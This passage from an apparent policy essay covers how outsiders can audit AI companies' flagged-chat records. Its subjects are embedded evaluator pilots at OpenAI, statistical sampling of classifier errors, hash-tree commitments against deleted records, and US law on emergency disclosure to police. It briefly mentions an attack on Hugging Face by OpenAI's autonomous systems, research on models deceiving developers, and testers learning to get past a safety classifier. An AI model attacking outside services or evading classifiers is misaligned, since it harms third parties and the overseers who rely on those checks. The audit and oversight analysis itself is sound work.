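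*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about developers that report only their best test runs. It describes three levels of access for outside testers. At the lowest, testers can send prompts and read the answers but learn little else. At the middle level, they also get substantial information about the model and limited access to its internal workings. At the highest, they get full access and can retrain the model. The length of access also matters. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

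These levels cover access to models but not to records of what customers did with them. A tester with full access to a model could learn how to get past its classifier and still not know whether the company's reviewers dismiss real threats.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest of their four levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They consider this level the peak of current practice. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. An audit report today should therefore list the company's statements that the auditor could not check. It should also give the conditions under which its findings hold, since an error rate measured on version 12 of a classifier may be wrong for version 13.

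### Inspecting records without taking copies

An auditor can read flagged records in a supervised room on the company's premises and leave with only notes and counts. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use, including escorts, accounts that deactivate automatically, and logs of every file a visitor opens. Nobody can stop a visitor from memorising a short recipe, so the company and the auditor could agree that only a chemist on the audit team opens weapons records.

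The company can also run searches on the auditor's behalf. The auditor might ask how many threats reviewers dismissed in under a minute last month, and receive only a number. But the auditor has to trust that the company searched the whole store. One way to check is to send 50 invented threats through ordinary accounts beforehand and see whether the search finds them. Small counts can still expose people. If a search finds one flagged user at a particular hospital, a colleague may know who it is.

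Brundage and colleagues suggest AI-written summaries for material too sensitive to share directly. Auditors would then have less unpleasant material to read, but they would still have to compare a sample of the summaries with the originals.

Inspectors who work inside the company for months can follow up on what they find. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, cites a commenter who proposed copying the New York Federal Reserve, which places teams inside the city's major banks. Bank examiners have a legal right to be there, but most AI evaluators depend on a contract. Some regulators have comparable powers over AI companies. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, for example, a data protection authority can demand any personal data it needs for its work and enter a company's premises. A company can challenge a regulator's demand in court,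 as OpenAI is doing in British Columbia, but it cannot refuse access by declining to sign a contract.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI after details emerged of an attack by its autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that without such access, someone who tests only a finished model can't tell whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it, or how staff respond when the monitoring finds something.

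OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The first assessments cover models during training and internal use, so they will not test how OpenAI handles customers' flagged chats. Some of the evidence is similar to what an audit of those chats would use, though. OpenAI said it would give Apollo access to monitoring systems and "flagged behaviors", and METR is due to receive monitoring records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Rules like those for these visits would matter just as much in an audit of customer records.

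According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the non-profit research lab Transluce, describes a six-week visit starting in early December. Transluce will see selected internal evaluations, a large number of transcripts from past training and testing, and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI has to approve the visiting staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and a workspace.

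The assessors' conversations are restricted too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee who contacts them but isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. This would be a serious gap in an audit of flagged records, because staff often discuss difficult cases in chat. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

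If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee is independent of the company's managers but belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI, so no outside body makes the final decision.

### What the assessors may publish

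OpenAI's earlier rules gave it more control over publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company reviewed and approved outside testers' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. One contract excerpt the company published classes the contract's own terms as confidential, so a tester bound by that clause would need permission to tell readers about the limits on its work.

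The new assessors can describe the limits on their work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including evidence. OpenAI cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the foundation's committee will receive its full findings.

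Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. If the logs are outside its scope and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it makes access to the underlying records more important.

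A statement about redactions can be short. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report says so. Readers still can't see the redacted text, but they know that someone independent has read it.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also call for time to fix problems before publication. Delaying publication makes sense for a jailbreak, which attackers could use, but is harder to justify for a finding that reviewers ignore their own rules, since publishing that would not help an attacker.

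Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disagreeing over its scope. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access and said the two sides were still talking. The announcement promised access to "selected" models and checkpoints without giving a number, so it doesn't settle the dispute. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

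GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter. A short pilot can test whether embedding assessors in a company is workable, but the company knows when they will leave and could behave differently afterwards.

### How many records to read

An auditor who can't read the whole store can still measure a classifier's error rate from a random sample. For 95% confidence, the number of records needed is approximately

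*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

where *p* is the true share of mistaken flags and *e* is the margin of error. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, 95% of which lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle. The auditor doesn't know *p* yet, so the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of three percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0009, or about 1,070 records. That is 3.6% of the hypothetical provider's 30,000-record store.

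The number of records an auditor needs hardly changes with the size of the store. For a two-year store of 730,000 records, an auditor would still need about 1,070, or 0.15% of them, so a company can't reasonably object that its store is too large to audit.

If the auditor judges 214 of the 1,070 flags to be mistaken, the estimated error rate is 20%, plus or minus about 2.4 percentage points, and the provider's claim that 95% of its flags are correct would clearly be false. Reading a 1,000-word extract from each record at 240 words a minute would take about 74 hours, or nearly 19 working days for one person limited to four hours a day. Reading full conversations of 6,000 words would take about 111 days, so a team might start with the extracts and read the rest of a conversation only when its extract leaves doubt.

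### Finding rare failures

A sample that measures common mistakes well can easily miss rare, serious ones. Suppose 30 of the 30,000 stored records are credible threats that reviewers wrongly dismissed. A random sample of 1,070 records would contain one of them on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none. The auditor should take a separate sample from the records where this mistake could occur. If reviewers dismissed 600 threats, an auditor who read 300 of them at random would find about 15 of the 30.

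To calculate the overall error rate, the auditor has to weight each group by its share of the store. Simply adding the 300 records to the main sample would skew the rate, because the auditor deliberately chose a group with more serious mistakes.

Dangerous exchanges that the classifier missed are harder to find because they aren't in the flagged store. If one in every 100,000 unflagged exchanges is a serious miss, an auditor would have to read about 300,000 random exchanges for a 95% chance of seeing one. If the auditor read 1,070 and found nothing, the true rate could be as high as 0.28%, or 168,000 misses among a month's 60 million exchanges.

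An auditor can use the classifier's scores to narrow the search for misses. Suppose 60,000 unflagged exchanges scored just below the threshold and include 480 of the month's 600 misses. A random sample of 1,000 of those exchanges would contain about eight misses. The other 120 misses scored low because the classifier didn't recognise the danger, and the auditor would probably find them only by writing test prompts or following up reports from victims and police. If the provider stores only flagged exchanges, the auditor has to rely on those two methods to find any misses.

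### Fixing the list before drawing the sample

Random selection doesn't help if the company can remove unfavorable records first. In the example with 6,000 mistaken flags, quietly deleting half of them would cut the apparent error rate from 20% to about 11%, and a random sample of the remaining 27,000 records would reflect the lower figure.

The company should commit to a numbered list of records before it knows which ones the auditor will choose. It can do this by giving the auditor the root of a hash tree, a single number that changes if anyone alters or removes a record. The auditor then selects record numbers using a random starting value that neither side controls, such as the next day's lottery result. The company produces those records with proof that each was on the list.

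Some of the sampled records may have been deleted for legitimate reasons, such as a user's request for erasure. The auditor should not replace them with others, because the company could then delete embarrassing records and give a plausible excuse. Suppose 50 of the 1,070 records are missing and 204 of the other 1,020 were flagged by mistake. The auditor can report that the sample's error rate is between 19.1%, if all the missing flags were correct, and 23.7%, if all were mistaken. Images of child abuse need a separate check by people who can lawfully see them.

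An auditor can't tell from a committed list alone whether the company left records off it. To test for omissions, the auditor can use ordinary accounts to create exchanges that should be flagged, then check whether they appear on the list. If the company leaves out a tenth of its flags at random, 50 such tests have a 99.5% chance of exposing at least one gap. The chance is much lower if the company omits only a particular kind of flag and the tests don't resemble it.

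### When a company may go to the police

An auditor usually needs a company's pattern of decisions and can do without names. Police need the name, and sometimes within minutes.

The Stored Communications Act generally prohibits the providers it covers from voluntarily giving users' messages to the government. Section 2702 of title 18 of the US Code makes an exception when a provider believes "in good faith" that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A similar exception covers account details such as a name, and neither exception requires the provider to disclose anything.

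In 2002, Congress removed the word "immediate" from the law's description of the danger that permits disclosure without a warrant. OpenAI's old threshold of "credible and imminent planning" was therefore stricter than the law required. Its newer criteria may be too loose, because it is harder to argue that disclosure couldn't wait for a warrant when the danger is vague. A company might then claim that users consented to disclosure by accepting its terms of service, but that argument is weaker if few of them read the terms.

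The exception also covers disclosure only to a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as a federal, state or local agency in the United States. On its face, the exception wouldn't have allowed OpenAI to send Van Rootselaar's chats directly to the Canadian police. An American company with a similar case could alert the FBI and ask it to pass on the warning.

Emergency disclosure can also be abused. Hackers posing as police reportedly obtained customer data from Apple and Meta in 2021 by sending forged emergency requests. A company should call the police force back on a number it has found independently, even if this delays disclosure by a few minutes.

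OpenAI reportedly made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. In the first half of the year, governments requested user content from it an average of 73 times per quarter. If the reported figure is right, OpenAI may now volunteer information more often than governments request user content.

To judge whether the threshold for referrals is right, outsiders would need to know how many cases reviewers considered, how many they referred, and what police found when they followed up. The Attorney General has to report to Congress each year on emergency disclosures of messages to the Justice Department, including those in investigations that closed without charges. That requirement doesn't cover disclosures to local police.

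### The case for and against earlier referral

People who plan attacks often reveal their intentions. A 2002 study of American school attacks by the Secret Service and the Department of Education found that in about four-fifths of cases, somebody else knew beforehand that the attacker was considering or planning the attack. Now a chatbot company may be the only one that knows. If it waits for a target and a date before referring a user to the police, it may learn them too late or not at all. Police can also check facts that a reviewer can't, such as whether the user owns a gun or has threatened someone before. Supporters of earlier referral can point to an arrest in Florida reported in October 2026, although an arrest doesn't establish that an attack would have followed.

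Civil-liberties advocates object that referring users to police earlier sends officers to the homes of many people who have only written something alarming. An armed officer at the door is dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. People who fear such a visit may stop describing violent or suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, and some may not tell anyone else. Referral also gives police private messages that they would normally need a judge's approval to read. If governments push companies to search chats for threats, a defendant could argue that the company was acting for the state, and a court might exclude the evidence.

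When a company loosens its threshold for referring users to police, the people it adds are, on average, less likely to be dangerous than those it already refers. Suppose a strict rule produces 100 referrals, five of them for people who would otherwise attack someone. A looser rule produces 500 referrals, seven of them for such people. The extra 400 referrals include two attackers, or one in 200, compared with one in 20 under the strict rule. If police stop half of the attackers referred to them, the looser rule prevents one more attack and sends police to 398 more people who were no threat.

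Many people would accept that trade if the attack were a school shooting and the visits were brief and polite, but they might not if some visits ended in violence or left people with a lasting police record. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how local police respond, which a company can't control and may not know.

Therapists have faced this dilemma since 1976, when the California Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable steps to protect the victim. The patient had told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the man and released him. He killed her two months later. A dissenting judge warned that the duty to protect would discourage patients from seeking treatment or speaking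 openly.

Unlike a therapist, who can question a patient in person, a reviewer at an AI company may have only text that could be fiction. That is a reason to have a threat assessment expert read the whole conversation, if there is time, before the company calls the police. In less urgent cases, the company could refer users to a crisis service or, with their prior consent, contact someone they trust.

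When a company reports a threat to the police, it should send the threatening passage with enough context to show whether the user was writing a story, and leave out unrelated confidential information. It should also preserve the full conversation and record who approved the disclosure and exactly what it sent.
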